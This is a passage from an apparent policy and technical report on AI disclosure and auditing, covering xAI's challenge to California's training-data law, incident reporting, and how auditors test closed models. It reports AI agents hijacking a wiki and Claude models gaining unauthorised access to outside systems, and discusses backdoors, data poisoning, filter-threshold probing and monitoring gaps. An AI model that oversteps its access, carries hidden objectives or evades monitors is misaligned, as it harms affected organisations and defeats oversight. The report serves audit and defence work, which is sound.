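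A second case shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki and written about 18,000 posts there over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay".

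OpenAI and some of its critics agree that the law should require more. After the Hugging Face incident, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

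OpenAI's new internal rule comes much closer than its May framework to properly stating what happens when a system is compromised. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, at any hour for the most severe alerts. The paged teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have paused the test on 27 June, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but METR did not examine that claim. The published plan still sets no time limit for warning a company attacked by OpenAI's models.

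## Deciding what to withhold

Even an honest developer has to withhold some things. A recovery plan that gives the location of the clean backup, for example, would help an attacker more than a customer. Developers usually give one of four reasons for withholding information: trade secrets, the privacy of people in the data, the risk of helping attackers, or the risk of lawsuits. A common mistake is to withhold a whole document when the reason applies to only a line or two. The table shows what each reason justifies keeping from each kind of reader.

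| Reason | Withhold from the public | Withhold from customers | Withhold from a regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The exact data mix, filtering rules, names of little-known suppliers | The same, except what they need to use the model safely | Nothing relevant to the check, provided the auditor does not also work for a competitor |
| Privacy | Documents about people; very small counts | The same | Personal details that the check does not need |
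| Help to attackers | Passwords, exact alarm levels, flaws not yet fixed | Passwords; flaws they can do nothing about | Working passwords and keys |
| Lawsuits | Legal advice; admissions that no law requires | The same | Legal advice |

### Trade secrets

Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Tern's developer could hardly claim that its use of Common Crawl is a secret, because most of its competitors use it too. Its decision to train four times on source code is more likely to qualify, because the company may have spent months on experiments to find that number, and a rival could copy it in an afternoon.

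The identity of a data source may or may not be a trade secret. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of legal data, which many developers would collect from courts' websites. Some may also use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia, which a rival could add if it learned of them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming material it obtained from other people as its own secret. xAI can answer that courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret, but this protects the combination, not the fact that it includes one well-known website.

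Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, so a provider cannot refuse to give the AI Office information just because it is a trade secret. Deciding what to tell customers is harder, because a business that rents Tern may be building its own model. The business needs to know which languages the developer tested, but not how many times Tern was trained on each dataset.

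### The claims in xAI v. Bonta

The main legal test of this argument is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training data law. The company sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that the state might demand more.

xAI's property claim relies on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The company argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets, and that publication would destroy them because their whole value lies in excluding others. It also objects that AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark information as confidential.

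In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Much depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality at the time. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says xAI's claim could be stronger because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022. On this reasoning, xAI has a better case for Grok-1, which it released in November 2023, before the bill was introduced, than for Grok-4, which it released after the governor had signed it.

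The speech claim relies on the First Amendment, which protects the right to stay silent as well as to speak. xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to publish particular content, and that the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. It says the law would also fail a less strict test, because consumers care about how a model performs and only competitors would use the details of its datasets. Sokhansanj finds the point about exemptions weak, since an exemption for defence systems does not obviously favour any opinion.

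Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to follow. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and a developer cannot tell whether its "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages. The statute also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, and the second phrase could include datasets that the company tried and rejected.

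### The ruling and the appeal

In an order dated 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. He did find that xAI had standing to sue, because the company wanted to disclose nothing further and California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

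On the property claim, the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. The company conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and did not allege that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge complained about "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). If a company fears that describing a trade secret in court would reveal it, the court can accept the details under seal.

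The speech claim came closest to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the main passages of the order. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a product, such as a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the information. He also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win with more evidence, but that was not enough for an injunction.

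He rejected the vagueness claim for now. The list of twelve items clarifies the phrase "high-level summary", and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. He left the difference between "training" and "development" for later.

Both sides must defend an awkward position. California needs the summaries to be detailed enough to help consumers but general enough to reveal no secrets. xAI has to argue that its rivals would learn a great deal from the same summaries and its customers almost nothing. That is possible, since rivals have the expertise to use a hint about sources, but it is hard to show without disclosing the hint. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries under AB 2013 without suing. Sokhansanj thinks the property claim would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted those summaries as sufficient.

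xAI appealed on 17 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Supporters of the state compared them to an ingredient label in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). They want the court to apply a more lenient test than Judge Bernal did, the one for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

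The court heard the appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only the temporary block. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends, but developers still have to publish in the meantime.

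The judges could also allow some disclosure requirements and block others. The Ninth Circuit did this with California's climate disclosure rules, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If xAI won a broad ruling on speech against AB 2013, companies could use the same argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

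Whatever the result, the March order is a useful guide for any developer that wants to claim a trade secret. The developer should write down the specific fact, why a rival would value it and who inside the company has access to it.

### Privacy

Tern's training data includes messages from an email service. Publishing those messages would do irreversible harm to people who never agreed to it, so privacy is a strong reason to withhold them from the public and from customers. Privacy is no reason to hide the fact that Tern was trained on emails, because that fact identifies nobody and the email users have an obvious interest in knowing it. Secrecy can also work against privacy. AI researchers supporting California told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)).

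Some summaries identify people. A table of health records by village might show that one village has a single patient with a rare disease, and a list of 200,000 domains will include some that are people's names. The developer could replace any count below ten with "fewer than ten" and leave out the domains of private individuals if it states how many it removed.

A regulator investigating a privacy complaint may have to see the personal data, but an auditor often does not need to. For instance, to check a claim that the developer removed phone numbers before training, the auditor could search the training data on the developer's computers and take away only the number of matches. A developer also cannot cite privacy as a reason to withhold personal data from the person it concerns, because EU data protection law generally gives people a right to a copy of their own data.

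### Help to attackers

Companies often refuse to describe their safeguards because attackers might read the description. Security engineers have argued about such secrecy for more than a century. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the usual answer to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used".

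The principle depends on separating a lock's design from its key. Designs tend to leak, because employees leave and attackers can buy the product and take it apart, and a leaked design may take years to replace. A key is small and its owner can change it in minutes, so engineers try to build systems in which only the key has to stay secret.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a good design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because a company that does so may feel safe while its system has many flaws. Openness also lets outsiders find those flaws. The US standards agency NIST, for example, requires full public descriptions of candidates for its cryptographic standards so that anyone can try to attack them. This works only if people study the design and the developer fixes what they find. Most researchers first tell the developer about a flaw privately, then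 publish it after there has been time to fix it.

Training data does not fit this scheme well, because it is neither a design nor a key. Someone who knows which websites a model will be trained on next can plant text on them, whereas knowing a lock's design does not let an outsider change the lock. Repairs are also slower, because deleting a poisoned document does not change a model already trained on it, and the developer has to retrain the model. Much of the data also belongs to other people, so a company cannot simply publish all of it for outsiders to check. These are good arguments against releasing a whole dataset, but three examples show that not every fact about the data is dangerous to disclose.

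An attacker does not need a published list of data sources to guess that a model will learn from the largest websites. Small, neglected sites are a more realistic target. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. Checking at each crawl whether a domain has changed hands is a better defence than withholding the list. The developer can publish the domains it has already crawled and withhold the dates of its next crawl.

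Suppose Tern's poisons filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above a threshold of 0.62. The threshold is of little use to an attacker who cannot see the scores, and an attacker who can send requests does not need it. If he writes 1,000 versions of a question in order of rising score, he needs only ten attempts to find the first one the filter blocks, halving the range each time (2^10 = 1,024). The developer can reasonably show the threshold only to the AI Office and its auditor, because users learn more from the error rates, but it should not count this secrecy as a safeguard.

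Kerckhoffs' principle suggests that a recovery plan should still work even if an attacker has read it. A backup that is safe only because its location is secret fails this test, but an offline backup that needs two people to open it passes, so the company can tell everyone that it exists and how quickly it can be restored. Publishing exact alarm levels, however, would help an attacker avoid detection. If the benefits office announced that it investigates when refusals exceed 20% for two days, an attacker could keep them at 19%. The office could instead publish that it monitors refusals and how soon it will warn claimants, and share the exact figure with its supplier and auditor.

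Companies may also want to hide the attacks that their system cannot resist. Hall and colleagues recommend instead that they state clearly what the system does not protect against. If Tern's filters are useless against a thief who has the weights, the thief will find out at once, but a customer might never know unless told.

### Exposure to lawsuits

The weakest of the four reasons for withholding information is that it could be used as evidence against a developer facing copyright claims. The developer's reluctance is understandable, but one purpose of disclosure is to let people find out whether they have a claim.

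A company can normally withhold its lawyers' advice from everyone, including a regulator. This privilege covers the advice but not the underlying facts. If the law requires Tern's developer to list a forum among its sources, the developer must list it even if it withholds a memo on whether copying the forum was legal. It also does not have to volunteer a legal conclusion, so "We crawled this site in May" is a complete answer to a question about sources.

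SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid being sued. A company might still label an embarrassing data source a trade secret. The public could not detect this from the redacted version, but a regulator with the full text could.

### Tiers, filings, inspections and redactions

These problems are much easier to solve if the developer writes one full record and prepares a version of it for each kind of reader. The versions can also change over time, because a flaw that is dangerous to disclose today may be safe to disclose once the developer has fixed it.

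Confidential filing lets a developer give a regulator information that is withheld from the public. Sokhansanj describes SB 53's trade secret protections as a "safety valve" that makes a property claim less likely to succeed, and AB 2013 has nothing comparable. But a filing helps the public only if the regulator has the staff to read it and is willing to act. It also creates another copy that attackers could steal.

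A company can let outsiders inspect its most sensitive material on site. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, the two sides agreed in September 2024 that the authors' representatives could examine training data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet access. Visitors could not bring phones or cameras. xAI cites the order in that case as evidence that courts regard training data as valuable, but the order also shows that a company can let its opponents inspect the data without publishing it.

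Inspectors need good search tools because one person reading 400 tokens a minute, without sleep, would take about 57,000 years to read Tern's 12 trillion tokens. They should be able to run their own search code. They should also compare the files' hashes with ones recorded during training, to check that the developer has not prepared a cleaner copy for the visit.

Redactions work best when the developer explains each one. SB 53 requires developers to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. A good explanation also gives the redaction's end date and names an independent person who has read the redacted text. That person can confirm that the redaction does not change the meaning, as METR did for most of OpenAI's redactions to its report on the July incident.

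### One record for four readers

Suppose Tern's developer has this internal record:

> 1. We crawled 2 million domains.
> 2. We bought medical questions from a broker called Marlbeck. They include the names of 40,000 patients.
> 3. Our poisons filter blocks requests that score above 0.62. Of 500 blocked requests, 410 were harmless.
> 4. The filter misses 3% of harmful requests in English and 11% in Polish.
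> 5. If the filter fails, Tern stops within 10 seconds. Two engineers can restore it from an offline copy in Lyon.
> 6. Our lawyers think that the patients could sue us.

| Line | Public | Business customers | AI Office | Auditor on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest 200,000 domains | The same | All 2 million | Can search the crawled text |
| 2 | Medical questions from a private supplier, with personal data | The same | The broker's name and the number of patients | Can search the questions, with names hidden |
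| 3 | The number of harmless requests | The same | The threshold too | The threshold, the scores and the test requests |
| 4 | A general warning until the developer fixes the flaw | Both figures, at once | Both figures, at once | The missed requests |
| 5 | The time limit and the existence of an offline copy | The same, and whom to call | The full plan, without passwords | Watches a test of the plan |
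| 6 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The public version could read:

> We crawled 2 million domains and attach a list of the largest 200,000. We also bought medical questions, which include personal data, from [name withheld as a trade secret; filed with the AI Office]. Our filter blocks any request about poisons that scores above [number withheld for security; checked by our auditor]. Of 500 blocked requests we reviewed, 410 were harmless. The filter misses some harmful requests, more in some languages than in others [figures withheld until 1 March while we fix this; sent to customers and the AI Office]. If the filter fails, Tern stops within 10 seconds, and we restore it from an offline copy.

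Line 4 is the hardest to handle. Publishing the 11% would encourage attackers to write in Polish. Publishing only the 3% would be worse, because it would mislead readers even though the figure is accurate. Customers need both figures immediately so that a pharmacy, for example, could pass questions in Polish to its staff. If there are thousands of customers, however, the figures will probably leak, so the developer should treat 1 March as a real deadline.

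Omitting the lawyers' opinion leaves no gap in the public version because the opinion did not belong in the record. The developer should keep legal advice in a separate document, or it may have to argue about which sentences are advice and which are facts.

This version would suit the EU template, which does not require the broker's name. California is harder because AB 2013 requires "the sources or owners of the datasets" and has no procedure for redactions. The developer could write "a commercial supplier of medical questions", though this may not be specific enough for a high-level summary. Until the courts or the attorney general settle whether it is, the developer should record why the name is valuable, in case it has to defend the omission.

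## Auditing the security of a closed model

When Tern's developer shows its blocking threshold and recovery plan only to an auditor, everyone else has to rely on what that auditor can find out. An auditor who can only send requests to Tern can learn a lot about its usual behaviour but very little about whether someone has tampered with it.

### What black-box tests can prove

Suppose an auditor sends Tern 10,000 requests drawn at random from its ordinary traffic, and none of them produces a dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

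(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

The auditor can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate. If Tern answers a million requests a day, that bound still allows up to 300 dangerous answers daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If the 10,000 requests were all in English, it does not cover requests in Polish. It also does not cover requests from attackers, who choose them carefully. Suppose a backdoor in Tern responds only to one particular sequence of four common words. With 5,000 words to choose from, there are 625 trillion possible sequences, so 10,000 random ones would have about a one in 60 billion chance of including the right one. The auditor would almost certainly get the same clean result with or without the backdoor.

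Black-box tests are much better at proving that a system is weak than that it is secure, because one successful attack is enough to prove weakness. A failed attack shows only that the team could not break the system with the time and knowledge it had. The auditor should therefore report the hours spent, the methods tried and whether the team knew how the safeguards worked. A filter that resisted four specialists for two weeks has passed a harder test than one that resisted a list of old attacks from the internet.

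### Backdoors that tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor better than chance. Its first result concerns black-box access. A dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature scheme, the kind of cryptography a bank's computer uses to check that an instruction is genuine. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that triggers the backdoor. A tester who found such an input through queries would in effect have forged a signature, so the result holds as long as the signature scheme is secure.

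The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. For certain simple models that learn from randomly generated features, a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with the architecture, the weights and all the training data. The developer can use the normal algorithm and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. This proof also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, and it does not cover the large language models behind today's chatbots.

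Neither result shows that any real product contains such a backdoor. But if clean tests cannot rule one out, an auditor also has to examine who trained the model, what they could change and what records they kept.

An outsider may be able to plant a simpler backdoor without access to the developer's computers. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute studied this kind of data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the larger models saw far more clean text. For the largest, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training tokens.

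Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that percentage were 0.1%, poisoning Tern would take 12 billion tokens, or about 96,000 books. The 250 documents used in the study would fill three or four books. The finding may not extend to much larger models, or to backdoors with more complicated effects than the one in the main experiments, which only made the model produce gibberish. It is still a good reason not to treat a large dataset as protection against poisoning.

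It also affects the records a developer should keep. If Tern learned from 10 billion documents, an auditor who read a million of them at random would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of 250 poisoned ones. A random sample is therefore nearly useless for finding poisoned documents, although it works well for estimating how much of the data is in Welsh. The developer needs a record of each document's source address, collection date and hash, and of the model versions that learned from it. If a website owner later reports that someone planted text on the site in May, the developer can find the affected documents and models in hours. The bill of materials described earlier would identify only the dataset, which could contain a billion documents.

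To help auditors detect tampering with random numbers, the developer can also log where the random seed for each training run came from, who could change it and which version of the code used it. An auditor could then rerun a small part of the training and compare the results. This check is more practical for small models, because the results may not match exactly when thousands of chips work in parallel.

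### Reconstructing a trigger

More recent work on poisoning offers defenders some good news. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies whether an attacker can use poisoned examples to install a trigger-recognition rule that a defender cannot work out. A rule can cover an unlimited number of triggers, such as every request in a certain writing style, so blocking known triggers is not enough.

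Kaneko argues that when an attacker poisons a model, the training process has to learn the backdoor's rule from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor will not work. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key can reach the weights only through the same examples.

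Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result has three limits. It assumes white-box access, so it does not help a customer of a closed model. It covers only backdoors installed through the labels of poisoned data, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues' attack uses the randomness of training, and other researchers have written backdoors directly into a model's weights. Most importantly for an auditor, it concerns reconstructing a trigger from known examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

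Kaneko mentions attack exercises and investigations after an incident as sources of those examples, and points out that an attacker can make triggers rare. A developer should therefore keep the full text of suspicious requests and answers after an incident. If it deletes them after 30 days, it may lose the material it needs to work out the rule.

### Three kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to break a safeguard, instead of guessing repeatedly. They can also examine the model's internal activity and train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability is merely suppressed. The paper also recommends access to "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation,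 code, data and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more emphasis on the advantages of black-box access, though it treats this as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. A black-box test examines the system's actual behaviour, works on any type of model and is easy to repeat. It also carries less risk to the developer, because an auditor who never receives the weights cannot leak them. Casper and colleagues address the risk of leaks by arguing that a developer can let auditors run white-box tests through a controlled interface or on its own premises.

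These positions are compatible, since different security claims need different evidence.

| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The service resisted stated attacks for a stated effort; failures on similar requests are below a calculated rate; users see the promised notice when a filter triggers | Backdoors; whether every customer gets the same model; who can change the system |
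| White-box | The model resisted attacks that use the weights; searches for known kinds of backdoor found none; the model behaves in a stated way without its filters | Where the data came from; new kinds of backdoor; weaknesses in the surrounding software |
| Documents, data and staff | Two people approve every change; the developer can trace each document; staff tested the recovery plan and acted on alerts | Whether the records are complete; how the model responds to a new attack |

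The last row matters because an attacker with a stolen password could use an administrator's account to rewrite Tern's system prompt without changing the weights. An auditor could study the weights at length without finding anything wrong, but the login records might quickly reveal the intrusion.

A 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic supports Casper and colleagues' view. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The sample was small, with only four teams and one model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the experiment also doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

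Even downloadable weights do not reveal a model's training data, because they are much smaller than the data. The model behind the hiring tool has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 15 trillion training tokens would take up about 60,000 gigabytes at roughly four bytes of text each, nearly 4,000 times as much. The weights cannot contain most of that text, so an auditor cannot use them to show that a poisoned document was absent.

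### How far interpretability helps

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Their most useful product for auditors so far is a detector that monitors a model's internal activity for signs of a particular behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built simple detectors for models in which they had deliberately planted backdoors. The detectors almost perfectly separated requests that triggered the backdoor from those that did not.

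However, the researchers had designed those backdoors themselves, and a hostile insider could design one to avoid the detector. As of December 2026, nobody can fully explain what a large model's weights do, so auditors cannot certify from the weights that nothing is hidden. Interpretability can give them leads, such as a strange phrase that triggers a detector, which they can then test and look for in the training data. If no detector reacts, auditors should report which tools they used and which behaviours those tools covered, without concluding that the model is free of backdoors.

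### Planning an audit

Suppose Tern's developer claims that nobody acting alone can change the system, and that Tern stops within 10 seconds if its filter fails. The developer hires an auditor to check both claims. The table shows what they might agree on in advance.

| Step | Agreement for Tern | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tern 2.1 as customers use it, including its filter, system prompt and administrator accounts | Auditing the model but not the software around it |
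| Criteria | Two approvals for every change; a stop within 10 seconds in every trial | "Appropriate safeguards", which almost any system can claim to have |
| Independence | A fixed fee, no shares and no other work for the developer | A fee or a future contract that depends on a good result |
| Access terms | Weights on the premises, a year of logs, and interviews with staff the auditor chooses | Only documents and staff the developer selects |
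| Evidence | The auditor picks the records and the times of the trials | Demonstrations the developer has prepared |
| Report | Results, failed trials, versions tested and anything the auditor could not examine | A certificate without the details |
| Right to publish | The developer has 14 days to request redactions for agreed reasons, and the auditor marks each one | A right for the developer to stop publication |

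The auditor could switch the filter off 59 times without warning. If Tern stops in time every time, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 5% (0.95 to the power of 59 is 0.048). Switching the filter off does not imitate an attack that makes it approve everything, so the auditor should also test a copy of Tern whose filter does that.

To test the approvals, the auditor could draw 60 of the year's 400 changes at random from the log. If 20 changes lacked a second approval, the chance of missing all of them would be about 3.5%. An intruder might have made a change without logging it, so the auditor should also calculate the hash of the weights running on the servers and compare it with the hash in the last approved entry, and do the same for the filter and the system prompt.

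The auditor must also check that the system under examination is the one customers use. The New York bias audits showed that an unsuitable sample can make almost any tool look good, and a clean copy of a model could similarly make an insecure service look secure. The auditor can send several hundred requests to the public service from ordinary accounts, run the same requests on the copy at the developer's premises, and compare the answers statistically.

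The developer may have good reasons to refuse some access, such as protecting patients' names, but the auditor should report what they could not see and which conclusions this affects. The report should also state when the audit stops being valid. For example, if the developer replaces the filter in June, an audit from May no longer covers Tern's response to a filter failure.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

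On 20 October 2026, METR published an external review of Anthropic's safety case (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Misalignment is a broader subject than security, but the monitoring that should catch a misaligned model should also catch one that an attacker has altered.

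The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. The first, argued over about nine pages, is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The eighth is that there is a low risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include a planted backdoor. This claim gets less than a page, although an appendix also covers weight security, the isolation of test environments and the monitoring of Anthropic's internal use.

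METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight". It worked only from the internal version of this document, without the wider access that Anthropic has since begun to provide. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but changed no conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement is less reassuring than it first appears, because a more capable model could remove the main reason for it.

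Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably have been too confident in the monitoring. The public can now correct for this to some extent, but it has to trust METR's judgement because it cannot see the examples.

The review is also limited as evidence about security because METR assessed only an argument and the evidence Anthropic chose to put in it. Unlike an auditor of Tern, METR did not attack the monitoring or search the logs for incidents Anthropic had missed. It could find weak arguments in the document but was unlikely to find false statements.

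METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and promised to update its review if changes in the next public version affected its opinions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, though this did not mean the risk was high.

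### More access, more redactions

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should be independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they evaluate.

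The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers progress faster.

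Compared with the October review, METR saw far more material, but readers could check less of it. The arrangement is still useful because METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the assessment rested only on the published evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

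A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A customer or regulator would want to hear this sort of finding from someone other than the developer.

Preparing material for an outsider can itself reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a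 set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no other cases as serious as the first four. Anthropic had missed the fourth incident because of how it chose which transcripts to search, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. An auditor should ask for an inventory of all the records before accepting a developer's selection.

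### Four levels of assurance

METR's access varied so much between its reviews that readers learn very little from the phrase "independently reviewed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026), which has more than 30 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits.

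Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder. Auditors at higher levels see more and depend less on what the company tells them. Level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for governments that do not trust each other. Its continuous checks would be designed to work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

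By this standard, METR's October review of the Risk Report falls at the lower end of the scale, because it relied on one document from the company. Employee-like access should allow a higher level, depending on whether METR can choose its own records and check them against the running systems. An audit of Tern that compared hashes on live servers would rely less on the developer's statements than an audit of its policies, but a developer might still prepare a special set of servers for the auditors.

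The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how secure the system is. An auditor could establish at Level 4 that a company's security was poor, so a buyer should ask for both the level and the findings.

Funding is a practical obstacle to independence. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies. These donations may reflect real concern about safety, but an organisation that sets standards for audits should disclose them and limit how much it depends on any one company's staff.

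### Legal duties to be audited

Most AI laws still let developers assess their own compliance. The EU AI Act, for example, requires no outside assessment for most Annex III systems, including hiring tools.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further for models with systemic risk. Its signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, with two main exceptions. A signatory does not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators test the model for particular systemic risks, which is narrower than auditing the company's accounts, logs and recovery plans.

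In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no independent audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates pushed for one in both states without success. Illinois became the first state to require such audits from frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

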